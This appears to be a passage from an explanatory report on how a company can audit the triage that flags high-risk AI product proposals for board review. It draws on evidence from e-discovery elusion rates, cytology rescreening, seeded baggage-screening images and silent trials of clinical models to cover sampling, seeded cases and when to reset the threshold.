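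The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) converted the percentages into counts. The keyword search had found about 180,000 to 230,000 relevant documents and missed about 86,000 to 210,000, so it had caught between 46% and 73% of them. The judge might have refused a new search anyway because of the cost, but the low elusion rate made the first search look much better than it was. Similarly, the invented company's elusion rate is only 0.4%, but its triage misses 16% of the high-risk cases.

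After a failed check, legal teams sometimes continue the review, draw a new sample and stop when it contains no relevant documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that this makes the results too optimistic, because a team is more likely to stop when chance has produced a favourable sample. Even if the company's triage never improved, it would have about a 92% chance of passing at least one of three such checks. The company should therefore fix the number of samples in advance and combine all the results.

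### When the second reader misses the danger too

A random sample reveals missed cases only if the reviewer recognises them. Laboratories that examine cervical smears have had trouble with this for decades. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most US laboratories calculate sensitivities well above 95% by rereading some negative slides, whereas large blinded studies put the true figure at around 80%. The second reading catches only about 30% of the missed abnormalities. If a laboratory catches 80 of 100 abnormal smears, then finds six of the other 20 by rereading every slide it called negative, it will calculate a sensitivity of 80 out of 86, or 93%.

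If the company's auditors were equally poor at recognising high-risk cases, a sample of 150 would appear clean about 85% of the time.

Renshaw and colleagues used a method that also measures the second reader's accuracy. At a Montreal laboratory, one person spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 smears, and then a different person read the slide in full without knowing the first verdict. The laboratory calculated the share of known abnormal slides that the quick reader had flagged, and used it to estimate how many abnormal slides both readers had missed. The laboratory's estimated sensitivity was 85% to 88%. Individual readers ranged from 64% to 100%, though some had read only a few hundred slides.

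The invented company could have a specialist spend two minutes on every intake form before triage, which would take about 67 hours a year. Suppose the specialist flags 17 of the 34 high-risk cases that triage later escalates, plus three that triage passes. The specialist seems to catch about half of the high-risk cases, so those three suggest that triage missed about six. The estimate will be too low if the specialist and triage tend to overlook the same dangers, for example because the form omits them.

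### Heavier sampling just below the threshold

Missed cases are more common just below the cut-off than further down. If the company reviewed all 297 cases that score between 0.5 and 1.0, it would find nearly four of the six missed cases, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about one.

The two groups need separate estimates. Applying the upper group's rate of 1.3% (four missed cases in 297) to all 1,655 cases would suggest 22 missed cases. If the company also reviews 150 of the 1,358 cases that score below 0.5, each high-risk case found in that sample represents about nine, while each one found in the upper group counts once.

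In the prostate trial, looking only near the threshold would have found cancers at a higher rate but missed most of those below the cut-off. The figures from Ankerst and colleagues imply that about 32% of the men with a PSA between 3.1 and 4.1 had cancer, compared with 11% of those below 1.1. But the higher group accounted for only about 15% of the cancers that a cut-off of 4.1 missed, while the men below 1.1 accounted for 21%.

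In AI review, a proposal can score low because the form has no question about its main danger. If five of the 40 high-risk cases were like this, triage would miss about four, and fewer than one of those would score between 0.5 and 1.0. The rest would score below 0.5, where only a random sample, a quick look at every form or a later incident could reveal them. The company should therefore keep some random review, even though it reveals fewer missed cases per hour.

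A standard proposed by New York State's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) combines the two approaches. Laboratories would re-examine at least 10% of the smears they had read as negative, choosing some at random and some from patients at increased risk of cervical cancer.

### Seeded cases as an audit

A seeded case is an invented proposal with a known answer that an auditor submits as if it were real. Earlier experiments used seeded targets to train people, but seeding can also measure how often triage catches high-risk cases. If triage escalated 17 of 20 seeded high-risk cases, its estimated sensitivity would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%. This range is narrower than the one from a clean random sample of 150, and it takes far less reviewing to get.

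Seeded cases can also test the auditors. Welsh laboratories quickly rechecked every smear they had read as negative. *Technological advances*, a review of the country's screening programme, reports that at least two laboratories added slides they knew to be abnormal to these rechecks.

The result depends on how realistic the cases are. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of fake threat images inserted into baggage X-rays at a European airport. They compared almost 1.2 million of these images with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the inserted images also found more of the real items, so the images were useful for measuring who performed well. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the inserted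 images.

Unrealistic images may explain some of the difference. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a sample of inserted images, and 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation. Screeners' familiarity with the images may also explain some of it. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but the share that screeners found rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

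To test AI review covertly, an auditor would ask a real product team to submit a false proposal in its usual optimistic language. The auditor could base the proposal on a past failure at another company and withdraw it after triage to save the board's time. Seeded cases can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought to write about. A company would also need many of them to judge individual reviewers. At the airport, each screener had to see about 100 images before the scores distinguished strong performers from weak ones with even modest reliability.

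### Running a new rule silently beside the old one

A silent trial, such as the first phase of the Saudi sepsis study, runs a new system on real cases without anyone acting on its output. *The silent trial* describes a hospital model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The model's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the area rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

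Hospitals also use the method to choose settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a British hospital trust ran software for prioritising X-rays without showing radiologists the results, then used the findings to configure it.

For the invented company, the most informative cases are those on which the old and new rules disagree. Suppose each rule escalates 345 cases, and 250 of them are the same. Reviewers would need to examine the 95 that only the new rule escalates. If they found four high-risk cases, the old rule must have missed at least four. The board already reviews the 95 that only the old rule escalates, so the company can also see which high-risk cases among those the new rule would miss. This comparison doesn't reveal high-risk cases that neither rule escalates.

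A reviewer should examine the disagreements before launch and be able to send any of them to the board, because it would be irresponsible to stay completely silent while a dangerous product launched.

### Reviewer time and disagreement

At a cut-off of 1.0, the company's board has room for only 55 more cases a year, so it can't do most of this work itself. If an audit takes an hour, a random sample of 150 cases takes 150 hours a year, or about three audits a week. Reviewing all the cases between 0.5 and 1.0 would add 297 hours. A company that uses two cut-offs already sends those cases to specialists, so it needs extra hours only for the random sample below 0.5. New York's proposed standard would count re-examined slides towards the reader's workload limit. An AI review programme should likewise count audits towards auditors' workload limits, so that they don't rush the work at the end of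 the week.

Auditors can also mistake harmless cases for high-risk ones. If they did this with 2% of harmless cases, a sample of 150 would produce three false discoveries on average, compared with 0.6 real ones. Scaled up to all 1,655 cases, those three errors would add about 33 to the estimated number of missed high-risk cases. A second reviewer should therefore examine every apparent miss independently, and the board should decide whether it would have changed or stopped the proposal.

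Knowing that something went wrong can influence an auditor's judgement. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes a Polish audit that traced invasive cervical cancers back to smears that laboratories had called negative up to 42 months earlier. The auditors mixed each of these slides with two others. Three experienced pathologists examined the whole set independently, and at least two had to agree on the result. A company investigating a harmful launch could likewise mix its intake form with forms from ordinary launches. In routine audits, it could add some cases that triage had escalated, which would also show how often the auditors recognise a high-risk case.

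### When to reset the threshold

Research offers little guidance on how often to recalibrate, that is, to re-estimate what the scores mean and adjust the threshold to match. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after deployment, found limited direct evidence about how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

A drop in escalations can give an early warning that triage is missing more high-risk cases. Suppose product teams learn which answers lower their scores, and every score falls by half a point. A cut-off of 1.0 would then escalate only the cases that would have scored at least 1.5 before. Escalations would fall from about 29 a month to 13, which the company could notice within a month or two. Missed cases would double from six to 12 a year, but the average number found in an annual sample of 150 would rise only from 0.6 to 1.0, so the company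 might need many years of samples to detect the change.

A fall in escalations could also mean that teams are submitting safer proposals. To tell which, reviewers could rescore a few old forms alongside similar new ones and check whether the answers match the products. They should do this whenever the form changes or teams start submitting a new kind of system, since the kidney model failed after both its patients and its images changed.

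One missed case is a poor reason to move the threshold. If a sample of 150 contained one missed case, the best estimate would be 11 among the 1,655, but the 95% confidence interval would run from one to about 60. Lowering the threshold would make more sense if several missed cases had scored just below it and the board or the specialists had time for the extra cases.

The company could reasonably check the number of escalations monthly, spread the random audits through the year, and reconsider the threshold annually or after a major change in the form or the products. For a few months after each reset, it could also keep running the old rule without acting on the results, to identify cases that only the old rule would have escalated. Those are the cases that reviewers might now miss because of the change.
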